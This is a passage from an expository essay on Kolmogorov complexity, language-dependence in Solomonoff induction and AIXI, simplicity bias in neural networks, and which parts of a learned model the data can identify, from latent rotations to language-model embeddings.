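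In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a measure of simplicity that seems to depend much less on anyone's vocabulary. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data *x* is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*:

*K*ᵤ(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }.

Here |*p*| is the length of the program *p* in bits, and *U* is the *reference machine*, in effect a programming language. *U* has to be *universal*, meaning that it can imitate any other computer when given a suitable program. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

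The complexity depends on *U*, but only to a limited extent. The *invariance theorem* states that for any two universal machines *U* and *V* there is a number *c* such that

|*K*ᵤ(*x*) − *K*ᵥ(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every *x*.

To see why, suppose *V* is LISP. Someone can write a LISP interpreter in the language of *U*. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest LISP program for *x* gives a program for *x* that runs on *U*, so *K*ᵤ(*x*) is at most *K*ᵥ(*x*) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. Both interpreters can be written without knowing *x*, so *c* does not depend on *x*.

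To use complexity for choosing between hypotheses, a learner can give each one a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so that every extra bit halves the weight. Now suppose that the translator between two languages is 100 bits long. A hypothesis may then be 100 bits shorter in one language than in the other. If its rival is equally long in both, the prior odds between them differ by a factor of

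2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰.

If the rival's length also changes by 100 bits, in the opposite direction, the factor is about 10⁶⁰.

Evidence can overcome even such a large factor. If every observation is twice as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, a hundred observations shift the odds by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. But evidence cannot shift the odds between empirically equivalent rivals, so the constant matters most in the cases where we wanted simplicity to decide.

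### How large is the constant?

*c* has no upper limit if we may choose any pair of languages. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a sensible universal machine and a string *s* of a million coin flips. He defines a rigged machine that prints *s* if its program is the single digit 0. If the program starts with 1, the rigged machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the sensible machine would, so it is universal too. A random program has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of printing *s* on the sensible machine, but more than ½ on the rigged one.

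In 1965, Kolmogorov expected complexity estimates based on different reasonable languages to agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands" (quoted in Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004, *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*). The complexity of *War and Peace* would then be more or less a definite number. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) also expresses the hope that the constant bounding the difference between estimates stays small for "natural" programming languages.

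Switching languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed constant, which matters little for a novel that takes millions of bits to encode. But the constant can have a very large effect on short strings, as *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) points out, and rival hypotheses can be short in this sense. A program only has to check a date and swap two words to turn "green" into "grue", so a difference of a few hundred bits between languages could easily reverse the preference. The languages that programmers actually use would all make "grue" the longer description, but the people who designed them all thought in terms of green.

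Müller tried to prove that some machines are more natural than others. The rigged machine needs only one bit to imitate the sensible one, but the sensible machine needs the million bits of *s* to imitate the rigged one. If unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate, a random walk that steps from each machine to one it imitates should spend most of its time at natural machines. The long-run share of its time at each machine would then measure how natural that machine is.

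But Müller proved that the set of all universal machines has no such long-run shares. He constructed an infinite chain of machines, each of which imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can continue along the chain and never return. Some smaller sets of machines do have long-run shares, but someone has to choose the set.

He traces the failure to the freedom to rename things. To measure how complex the state of a box of gas is, we have to encode it as a string, and we might list the particles' positions before their velocities or after. Changing the code has the same effect as relabelling a machine's outputs, and the relabelled machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did. So the pattern of imitation can't identify the right labels. The symmetry Goodman found between two colour words also holds here between whole languages.

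Müller concludes that all other attempts to remove the constant must fail too. His theorems cover only his own construction, so he is arguing by analogy, but an obvious alternative has the same problem. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider accepting only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, and note that we would then have to choose the standard. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a code for programs, and suggests, a little more hopefully, that it is easier to argue that a code is natural than that a machine is.

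### Agreement about predictions

Solomonoff proposed a way to predict that uses all programs at once instead of just the shortest. Imagine that we feed coin flips to a universal machine *U* as its program. The probability that its output begins with *x* is

*M*ᵤ(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs *p* whose output begins with *x*. Short programs contribute most. After observing *x*, the learner gives the next observation *y* the probability *M*ᵤ(*xy*)/*M*ᵤ(*x*).

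We can score predictions by their *log loss*. A learner that gave probability ½ to what actually happened loses 1 bit, one that gave it ¼ loses 2 bits, and so on. Any program for another machine *V* also runs on *U* if we put an interpreter of *c* bits in front of it, so *M*ᵤ(*x*) is at least 2^(−*c*) times *M*ᵥ(*x*). In terms of total loss *L*, this means that

*L*ᵤ(*x*) ≤ *L*ᵥ(*x*) + *c*.

Using the "wrong" language therefore adds at most *c* bits to the total loss, however long the record is. With a 100-bit translator, the extra loss over a million observations averages no more than 0.0001 bits per observation.

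This bound limits the total loss, but the loss can come at any time and take the form of a very confident mistake. Suppose that green and grue are the only hypotheses about the emeralds, and that each speaker's own hypothesis is 20 bits shorter in their language, which gives it prior odds of about a million to one. Until 2030 neither speaker loses anything, because both hypotheses predict every emerald correctly. The grue-speaker then gives a probability of about one in a million to the first new emerald of 2030 being green. If it is green, the grue-speaker loses 20 bits at once and agrees with the green-speaker from then on.

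Hutter (2009) explains in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that Solomonoff's predictions converge to the true probabilities if a computable process generates the data. This holds for every universal machine, so two learners with different languages will eventually make the same predictions.

But they need not have the same model. For a learner that only watches the two lamps, the odds between Model A, with its hidden switch, and Model B, in which lamp 2 copies lamp 1, never move from where the learner's language put them. An ordinary programming language would probably favour Model B, because it makes fewer random choices. A language with a built-in command for "noisy copies of a hidden switch" could favour Model A. Two learners that use these languages can predict the lamps equally well for ever while one believes in the switch and the other does not. Forcing lamp 1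 would settle the matter, but then the experiment has chosen the model, and simplicity has not. (The theory of condensation, which has a version based on Kolmogorov complexity, explores whether stricter demands on how descriptions are organised would make learners share more.)

Agreement about predictions also has limits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, though no computable process generates such a sequence. For any two fixed languages, the difference in complexity per observation shrinks to zero as the record grows, but once the record is fixed, we can find languages in which its complexity differs by as much as we like.

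A more practical problem is that no computer can run Solomonoff's method. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every computable predictor fails on some sequence that a computer can generate. We can build this sequence by always choosing an outcome to which the predictor gives a probability of at most ½, so the predictor loses at least 1 bit at every step and never learns the pattern. A predictor that learns every computable pattern therefore cannot be computable, and real learners can only approximate it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that different computable approximations do not always converge with one another. So anyone who uses approximations to get around incomputability can no longer rely on convergence to answer the objection that the method depends on the learner's language.

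### Learners that act

A learner that also chooses actions can do much worse. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that extends Solomonoff's method. It places a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the action with the highest expected reward, with rewards between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent can press a left or a right button. Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that gives most of its weight to the hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent keeps pressing left, but never gives a reward again once the agent presses right. While the agent presses left, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as an ordinary prior, so its probability never falls. The agent will therefore keep pressing left as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from doing so. The same construction works for any computable behavior. In a game that rewards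 correct guesses, it can keep an agent following a strategy that is right a third of the time, even though tossing a coin would be right half the time.

The rigged machine needs only about −log₂ ε extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, or about 10 bits if ε is 0.001. This would barely affect a passive predictor, but the agent may never recover, because its prior leads it to avoid the one experiment that would show the prior to be wrong. It is like a learner that could tell Models A and B apart by forcing lamp 1 but is convinced that touching the lamp would be fatal.

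Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but Müller found that "unnatural" is hard to define. Leike and Hutter also discuss agents that explore more than their expected reward would justify. One of these, BayesExp, approaches the best achievable reward on average over time, whichever machine defines its prior. To do so, it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It could also meet this standard by entering a trap where its later actions make little difference.

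### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's theory justifies Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses, though many people have thought it does. Solomonoff's predictor succeeds because, for every computable process, it gives each possible outcome at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the process does. It is not clear what a preference for short programs adds to this explanation. We can construct the same class of predictors by feeding the machine random bits that are not fair coin flips, and then a shorter program need not be more probable.

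Sterkenburg also points out that every way of assigning probabilities corresponds to some code in which probable things have short descriptions. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that any prior is a "simplicity" bias in some language, and they propose replacing simplicity with *accessibility*, which they measure from a learner's "information vantage point". They give the universal machine access to everything the learner already has, such as its software, stored data and the internet, and count only the additional bits a program needs. A learner could easily have written a program that guesses *f*(*x*) = *x* after one data point, but it couldn't have picked out the cubic until it had seen all three points.

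They prove that another predictor can do better than this one by more than a constant only if its code contains information about the data that the learner didn't have. No learner can produce such information from nothing. This is a good answer to the objection that the learner should have used a different prior, but it does not make the prior independent of the learner. Like Goodman's entrenchment, it relies on what the learner has inherited, so a learner that had inherited many books about grue would have a different starting point.

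### Simplicity in neural networks

Neural networks seem to be biased toward simple functions even though nobody explicitly programs that bias. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) examines the functions that a network computes when its weights are random, where each function takes a string of zeros and ones and returns a single zero or one. The probability of getting a function falls roughly exponentially with its complexity, which the researchers estimated with a standard compression algorithm because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly. The bias hardly depends on how they draw the weights, and other measures of complexity give similar results. This gives some support to Kolmogorov's view that reasonable languages mostly yield similar measures of complexity.

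Training may strengthen the preference. Engineers often use *weight decay*, which pushes a network's weights towards zero. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision. He proves that the smallest total size of the weights with which such a network can compute a function *f* approaches

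*K*(*f*) / log₂ *K*(*f*)

as *K*(*f*) grows, if we measure size in suitable units. So a network with the smallest possible weights for its data would be close to the simplest explanation. But the result applies only to the best possible network, which training might not find. Musat's preliminary work suggests that the usual random distributions of weights do not reproduce Solomonoff's prior over functions.

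The bias also depends on the design of the network. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that Teney and colleagues built networks biased toward complex functions by using special activation functions, the rules that turn a unit's input into its output. It also describes a finding that transformers, the networks behind most language models, are so extremely biased toward simplicity that they fail to learn the right function from some noisy data that researchers can construct.

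*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that anyone who explains the success of neural networks by their simplicity bias assumes that this bias is the right one for the data. Sterkenburg makes a similar criticism. He finds it interesting that networks favour functions that a particular algorithm compresses well, but sees no reason to treat this as an approximation to a universal standard. He thinks it would be more useful to find out for which kinds of data the bias works.

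All of these results concern the function a network computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. Two networks can compute the same function using different latent variables, and *K*(*f*) is then the same for both. Weight decay may still favour one of them, but which one depends on which variables the architecture can compute with small weights.

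## Which parts of a learned model does the data fix?

Two networks that compute the same function can differ internally only in certain ways. Most changes to a network's variables also change its predictions, so data can rule them out. *Identifiability* is the question of which changes to a model leave all its predictions the same. Data can fix only the features that none of these changes affects.

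More formally, suppose a family of models assigns a probability distribution over observations to each setting θ of its parameters. The family is identifiable if

*P*(*x*; θ₁) = *P*(*x*; θ₂) for every observation *x* implies θ₁ = θ₂.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate identifiability with two models of a coin. The first has one parameter, the probability of heads. It is identifiable because the frequency of heads reveals the parameter, given enough flips. In the second, a computer draws a hidden number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is zero or more. The probability of heads depends only on μ/σ, so a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, as does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of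 20. The flips fix the ratio but not μ or σ. A better algorithm would not help, because identifiability is a property of the family of models, not of the method that fits it.

### A rotation that no data can detect

Suppose every picture in a large collection shows a disc. Its brightness *s*₁ and its size *s*₂ vary independently, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. One learner has exactly these two latent variables, and a *decoder* that turns each pair of values into a picture. A second learner uses the same pair rotated by 45 degrees:

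*t*₁ = (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/√2, *t*₂ = (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2.

The new variables have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and covariance (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For variables that are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means independence, so *t*₁ and *t*₂ are also two independent standard Gaussians. The second learner's decoder first undoes the rotation,

*s*₁ = (*t*₁ + *t*₂)/√2, *s*₂ = (*t*₂ − *t*₁)/√2,

and then draws the picture as the first learner's decoder would. Both models therefore produce every picture with the same probability, although every latent variable has changed.

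| Disc | First learner (*s*₁, *s*₂) | Second learner (*t*₁, *t*₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| One unit brighter | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| One unit larger | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Brighter and larger | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

The second learner has no variable for brightness. We can't call *t*₁ artificial just because it mixes brightness and size, since brightness is equally a mixture of *t*₁ and *t*₂, just as "green" can be defined using "grue" and "bleen".

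Any other angle works as well as 45 degrees, because the density of two independent standard Gaussians is proportional to exp(−(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, and rotation preserves that distance. Statisticians have known the problem for decades as the indeterminacy of *factor rotation*. It arises, roughly, because there are more unknowns than equations. When *n* Gaussian latents combine linearly into *n* observed quantities, the model has *n*² mixing weights, but a Gaussian distribution has only about *n*²/2 separate covariances to determine them.

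### Latents that are not Gaussian

A learner cannot detect the rotation because a cloud of Gaussian points is round. Suppose instead that brightness and size are uniform between −1 and 1, so the points fill a square. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the square stands on one corner. When *t*₁ takes its largest value, *t*₂ can only be 0, so the two are no longer independent. A learner that requires independent latents can therefore reject *t*₁ and *t*₂.

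*Independent component analysis* assumes that the observations are an invertible linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian sources. Under this assumption, the data fixes the sources up to their order and scale. In one demonstration by Hyvärinen and colleagues, the method recovers four distinct signals from four recordings that look like noise.

The result depends on the mixture being linear. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998; developed in their 1999 journal article) proved that without any limit on the mixing function there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ by much more than order and scale. In a well-known construction, we start with any two observed quantities, such as people's height and weight, and replace each person's weight by its percentile among people of the same height. The percentile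 has the same distribution at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two together determine the weight. Height therefore qualifies as one of two independent sources. But weight would qualify in the same way if we started from it instead, so we cannot tell from independence which quantity is the real source.

In another construction, from *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning*, Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2022) take two independent latents that are uniform on the square from −1 to 1, and rotate the points inside a circle around the square's centre. In their illustration, the circle has a radius of 0.9 and a point at distance *r* from the centre turns by 3.6(*r* − 0.9) radians, which is zero at the edge of the circle and about a quarter turn halfway to the centre. Turning a thin ring does not change its area, so the points still fill the square evenly and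 the new latents are still independent. Halfway to the centre, the first new latent is roughly the old second one, but outside the circle both latents are unchanged, so no single relabelling converts one pair into the other.

This example refuted a published theorem. In 2021, Wang and Jordan argued that latents are identifiable, up to reordering and separate rescaling, if they can take every combination of their possible values. They added another assumption in a revised version, but Ghosh and colleagues find it unclear what that assumption requires of the data-generating process.

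### Learning the factors behind pictures

Machine learning researchers took up the same problem under the name *disentanglement*. A representation is disentangled if changing one real factor, such as the size of an object, changes only one of its variables. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled data alone. If **z** consists of two or more independent latent variables and has a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions *f* give *f*(**z**) the same distribution as **z** but make each new variable depend on all the old ones almost everywhere.

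We can construct such a function from the rotation above by stretching each latent until it is a standard Gaussian, rotating, and then undoing the stretching. If a method finds a perfectly disentangled representation of **z**, that representation is thoroughly entangled with respect to another model that has *f*(**z**) as its latents and generates the same pictures. The method has only the pictures as input, so it fails for one of the two models.

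The theorem leaves open whether a method might succeed in practice if its inductive bias suits the pictures. To find out, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a few latents and reconstruct it from them. They compared six leading methods, each with six strengths of the penalty meant to separate the factors, and trained every combination from 50 random starting points on seven sets of pictures. They knew the true factors behind these pictures and scored the results with six measures of disentanglement.

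The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Scores that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, were not a reliable way to identify the good runs. Choosing the settings that had done best on another set of pictures, by another measure, matched or beat a random choice 54.9% of the time. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and found that the measures did not always give consistent results about what was disentangled.

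The numbers come from small networks and simple pictures, so they are mainly of historical interest. But the theorem still applies to any method that learns from unlabelled, independently drawn examples and does not restrict the decoder.

### What restores identifiability

One remedy is to restrict the functions that can turn latents into observations, as linear independent component analysis does. Another is to use data with more structure than a set of unrelated images.

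Suppose the pictures are frames of a film. The disc's brightness changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one frame and the next, while its size changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. Brightness in one frame is uncorrelated with size in the next, but the covariance between *t*₁ in one frame and *t*₂ in the next is (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4. A learner that requires latents to change independently over time can therefore reject the rotated pair, even though all the variables are Gaussian. If brightness and size changed equally quickly, the covariance would be zero and the rotation would again be undetectable.

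Labels can help in the same way. Suppose each picture is labeled with which of two factories made the disc, and that among discs from the first factory, brightness has variance 4 and size has variance 1. Among those discs, *t*₁ and *t*₂ have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that time structure or such auxiliary variables can make even general nonlinear models identifiable, if the distributions of the latents vary enough. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) extends this approach to hidden concepts that differ between classes of observations. If the classes are diverse enough, the data identifies the concepts without assumptions about their type or the functions involved, and with less diversity it can still identify some of them.

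The learner can also intervene. A dimmer that changes only the disc's brightness moves *s*₁ alone, but it moves both *t*₁ and *t*₂. A learner that expects each control to affect one latent will prefer brightness and size as its latents.

All these remedies need an assumption as well as richer data. If *t*₁ and *t*₂ were the quantities that developed independently over time, the learner watching the film would settle on them and not on brightness and size. (The theory of natural latents gives other conditions, under which two learners that predict alike can translate each other's latent variables.)

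### Which causal structures passive data can separate

Passive observation of the two lamps could not distinguish Model B, in which lamp 2 copies lamp 1, from Model C, in which lamp 1 copies lamp 2. If the switch is visible too, the learner records three variables. If one arrow connects each lamp to the switch, the two arrows can point in four combinations of directions.

| Causal structure | Are the lamps correlated? | Are they still correlated at a fixed switch position? |
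|---|---|---|
| lamp 1 ← switch → lamp 2 | yes | no |
| lamp 1 → switch → lamp 2 | yes | no |
| lamp 1 ← switch ← lamp 2 | yes | no |
| lamp 1 → switch ← lamp 2 | no | yes |

In the last structure, the lamps operate the switch. The lamps are independent, but once we know the switch position, the state of one is evidence about the other. Passive data can therefore distinguish this structure from the first three, but not those three from one another. The first three form a *Markov equivalence class*. Two causal graphs belong to the same class if they connect the same pairs of variables and if arrows from two unconnected variables meet at the same places in both graphs. Forcing the switch distinguishes all three, because both lamps then respond in the first structure, only lamp 2 in the second and only lamp 1 in the third.

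Kori and Russo note that passive data can usually identify a causal graph only up to its Markov equivalence class, even if the learner has recorded every common cause and no influences happen to cancel out. Further assumptions can narrow the class. For two standardised Gaussian variables, the equations *x*₂ = *bx*₁ + noise and *x*₁ = *bx*₂ + noise fit equally well. If the relation is linear but the variables are not Gaussian, the noise is independent of the supposed cause only in the true direction. The mathematics is the same as in independent component analysis, with the noise terms as the hidden sources.

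A world model contains more than a causal graph, and Kori and Russo argue that we have to ask separately for each component what is identifiable.

| Component | What may remain open, under suitable assumptions |
|---|---|
| Latent state as a whole | an invertible linear map and a shift; with stronger assumptions, only order, scale and shift |
| Objects | which slot in the model holds which object |
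| Causal graph, from passive data | the direction of some arrows |
| Effects of actions | matching changes to the names of actions and of the things they affect |

The last row requires more than recordings of actions and their results. Suppose a robot learns from films of a human operator who only pushes blocks that look light. Its model might correctly predict that a block moves whenever the operator pushes it, but wrongly predict that pushing would move any block. The model's predictions give the effects of actions only if the operator chose actions at random, or if the model includes everything that influenced both the action and the result. Every action must also have some chance of occurring in every situation.

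The changes to the components must also match. If a robot's model swaps the slots for the red block and the blue block, it must also swap the actions "push the red block" and "push the blue block", and the values assigned to moving each block. Otherwise each component could be correct up to relabelling while the robot pushes the wrong block. Kori and Russo conclude that the right standard of identifiability depends on whether the goal is to predict, intervene or decide.

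### Language models with identical predictions

The results about pictures may seem to imply that nothing inside a neural network is identifiable, but for the last layer of many networks there is a strong positive result. A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. It turns the preceding text *x* into a vector **f**(*x*), the *embedding*, and has another vector **g**(*y*), the *unembedding*, for each possible token *y*. The probability of *y* is

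*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(**f**(*x*)·**g**(*y*)) / Σ exp(**f**(*x*)·**g**(*y*′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens *y*′. Many image classifiers have the same form, with labels in place of tokens.

Suppose that two such models, both with *M*-dimensional vectors, give the same probability to every token after every text. Then an invertible matrix **A** converts the embeddings of one into those of the other:

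**f**(*x*) = **A** **f**′(*x*) for every *x*.

The proof is short. Choose a reference token *y*₀ and write **g**₀(*y*) for **g**(*y*) − **g**(*y*₀). Taking logarithms gives

log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*y*₀ | *x*) = **f**(*x*)·**g**₀(*y*).

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side is too. If we choose *M* tokens whose vectors **g**₀(*y*) are linearly independent, we get *M* linear equations for the *M* coordinates of **f**(*x*). Solving them gives **f**(*x*) as a fixed matrix times **f**′(*x*).

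The proof requires a *diversity condition*, which is that the embeddings and the vectors **g**₀(*y*) must each span all *M* dimensions. This is easy to satisfy for a model like GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The rest of the network can have any design, and that design can differ between the two models.

The result is stronger than the ones for pictures because the last step of the model is a fixed, simple function. The data fixes what a *linear probe*, which predicts a property from a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, can read from the embedding. If a probe works on one model, a probe with adjusted weights works on the other. But the data doesn't fix what any single coordinate means, because a rotation is also an invertible linear map. The theorem covers only the last layer, and there is no comparable result for earlier layers.

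### Nearly identical predictions

Two separately trained networks almost never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked whether networks with nearly the same predictions must have nearly the same embeddings, up to a linear map. They first measured closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

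KL(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) log [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *q*(*y* | *x*)],

where the sum runs over the labels *y* and we average the result over the inputs *x*. This is the natural choice, because standard training minimises the KL divergence between the data and the model, apart from a constant. They proved that it can be as small as we like while no linear map relates the embeddings.

Their construction works as follows:

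1. Give every label an unembedding vector of the same length ρ, each pointing in a different direction.
2. Place the embedding of each input closest in angle to the vector of its correct label, so that the inputs form one cluster per label.
3. Make a second model by permuting the labels' vectors, and move each cluster along with its label, keeping the angle between them.
4. Increase ρ.

The permutation changes which labels are neighbours. In one model the cats might lie between the dogs and the trucks, and in the other between the ships and the frogs. Both models still give the highest probability to the same label for every input, and that probability gets close to 1 as ρ grows. They differ only in the probabilities they give to labels that are extremely unlikely under both.

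KL divergence gives such disagreements very little weight. Suppose the first model gives a picture of a cat a one in a million chance of being a dog and a one in a trillion chance of being a truck, while the second swaps these two figures. A dog is then a million times more likely than a truck under the first model and a million times less likely under the second. These ratios differ by a factor of a trillion, but the KL divergence is only about 0.000014.

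Nielsen and colleagues simulated such pairs. They compared the two sets of embeddings using the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if the sets are linear transformations of each other and close to 0 if they have almost no linear relation.

| Length ρ of the unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

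Something similar happens in trained networks. The researchers trained classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one network, the cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The networks performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation of their embeddings was only 0.55. This illustrates how the clusters can be rearranged, but it doesn't illustrate the theorem, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small. Using only two dimensions also nearly forces the ten clusters to line up around a circle, so larger embeddings may behave differently.

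### A stricter measure of closeness

To get a guarantee, we need a distance between models that is sensitive to differences on unlikely labels. Nielsen and colleagues define one from the log-probabilities, which are large negative numbers for unlikely labels. Roughly, it rescales each model's log-probabilities and measures how much the difference between the two models' values varies across inputs and labels. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the suitably transformed embeddings is at most 2*M*ε, on a scale where 1 means they have nothing in common.

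The bound is only informative if ε is below 1/(2*M*), or 0.25 for two-dimensional embeddings. The distance between the CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55, so the bound is not informative for them. In a simpler classification task, the researchers varied the width of the networks from 16 to 256 units per layer. Wider networks were closer to each other by the new measure and had more similar embeddings, which suggests that larger networks have an inductive bias towards shared representations.

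*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler measure, the *logit distance*. The *logits* are the scores **f**(*x*)·**g**(*y*) before the model turns them into probabilities, and the logit distance is the root mean square difference between two models' centred logits. A small logit distance does imply that the models' embeddings are nearly linear transformations of each other, provided the logits vary enough in every direction.

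A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if neither model gives any label a probability below some minimum τ. In that case,

(logit distance)² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the KL divergence is at least 23 million. The KL divergence between the two models would have to be extremely small for us to learn anything about their embeddings from this result.

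The difference matters for *distillation*, in which engineers train a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". Students usually learn to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher's predictions. On a set of images with labelled attributes, a student trained this way did not keep the attributes linearly separable, so probes for them had very low accuracy. A student trained to minimise a version of the logit distance preserved this separability much better.

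The data fixes the embeddings up to a linear map only if the learner has the exact probabilities, including those of very unlikely tokens. A token with a one-in-a-trillion chance of following a given text will probably never appear after it in any training set. The probability a real network assigns to such a token, and therefore part of the geometry of its embeddings, comes mostly from the network's inductive bias.

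### Properties that all equivalent models share

Researchers often find the same linear patterns in different language models. For example, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is often parallel to the one from "lucky" to "luckiest". In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) asked which of these patterns must appear in every model that makes the same predictions.

Marconato and colleagues do not assume the diversity condition or an equal number of dimensions. Without these assumptions, a model's vectors can have components that never affect a prediction. For instance, if all the unembedding differences lie in a plane, we can move the embeddings in any way at right angles to that plane without changing any product **f**(*x*)·**g**₀(*y*). Marconato and colleagues prove that two models have the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their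 vectors that do contribute. The number of contributing dimensions is also the same in both models, so it depends only on the predictions.

Parallel vectors illustrate the consequences. Within the contributing dimensions, the two differences between words are parallel exactly when there is a number β such that, after every text *s*,

log [*p*(easy | *s*) / *p*(easiest | *s*)] = β log [*p*(lucky | *s*) / *p*(luckiest | *s*)].

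This equation involves only predictions, so if it holds in one model, it holds in every equivalent model. But outside the contributing dimensions, vectors that are parallel in one model can point in different directions in an equivalent one.

Suppose we append "Is the text written in English?" to a text and look at the probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no". In some models, a linear probe can recover these probabilities from the embedding of the text without the question. Marconato and colleagues trace this to a linear relation between the embeddings with and without the question. If that relation involves only the contributing dimensions, it too holds in all equivalent models or in none.

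Real models show more regularity than these theorems guarantee. Researchers find parallel vectors in plots of the complete embeddings, where large distortions outside the contributing dimensions would hide them. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the number of dimensions might happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or that training and architecture favour some equivalent models over others. Agreement between networks may therefore reflect a shared inductive bias as well as shared data.

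### Objectivity as invariance

One natural proposal is that the objective part of a model is whatever stays the same under all the changes that make no difference to its predictions. The philosopher Robert Nozick defended a more general idea in *Invariances* (2001), where he defined an objective fact as one that is "invariant under all admissible transformations". Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, applies this definition to machine learning. His main physical example comes from special relativity. Observers who move relative to one another disagree about the length of a rod, but they agree about the spacetime interval between two events,

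d*s*² = c²d*t*² − d*x*² − d*y*² − d*z*².

By this standard, the interval is objective but the length is not. Similarly, rotating the latents behind the pictures of discs changes what each variable stands for but preserves the distance between a picture's latents and those of the average disc. In a language model, the coordinates of an embedding can change while the ratios between token probabilities stay the same.

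Lopez-Paz is mostly interested in another kind of transformation, a change of environment. In an example he takes from earlier work, *X*₁ causes *Y* and *Y* causes *X*₂. Both *X*₁ and the noise in *Y* have a standard deviation of *e*, which differs between environments, while the noise in *X*₂ always has a standard deviation of 1. The best linear prediction of *Y* from *X*₁ alone always has a coefficient of 1. The best linear prediction from *X*₂ alone has a coefficient of *e*²/(*e*² + ½), which is 0.33 when *e* is 0.5, 0.67 when it is 1 and 0.89 when it is 2. Only the first relation is invariant, and it is also the causal one. But a learner that only minimises its error will use both variables, because *X*₂ adds information about *Y*.

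Changing the environment thus provides some of the information that an intervention would, without anyone setting a variable directly. However, Lopez-Paz acknowledges that there is little evidence that *invariant risk minimisation*, a training method based on this idea, works better in practice than ordinary training.

To apply the definition, we also have to decide which transformations are admissible. If we admit none, every detail of a model is objective, including the names of the switch positions, but if we admit too many, even the difference between brightness and size disappears. The mathematician Hermann Weyl, who held a similar view of objectivity, conceded that it might not always be clear from nature which transformations are the right ones. Federica Russo, who studies causal reasoning in the social sciences, finds "no golden recipe" for choosing the environments in which to test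 a relationship. James Woodward, a philosopher of causation, concludes that when we call a relationship invariant, we must also specify the changes under which it is invariant.

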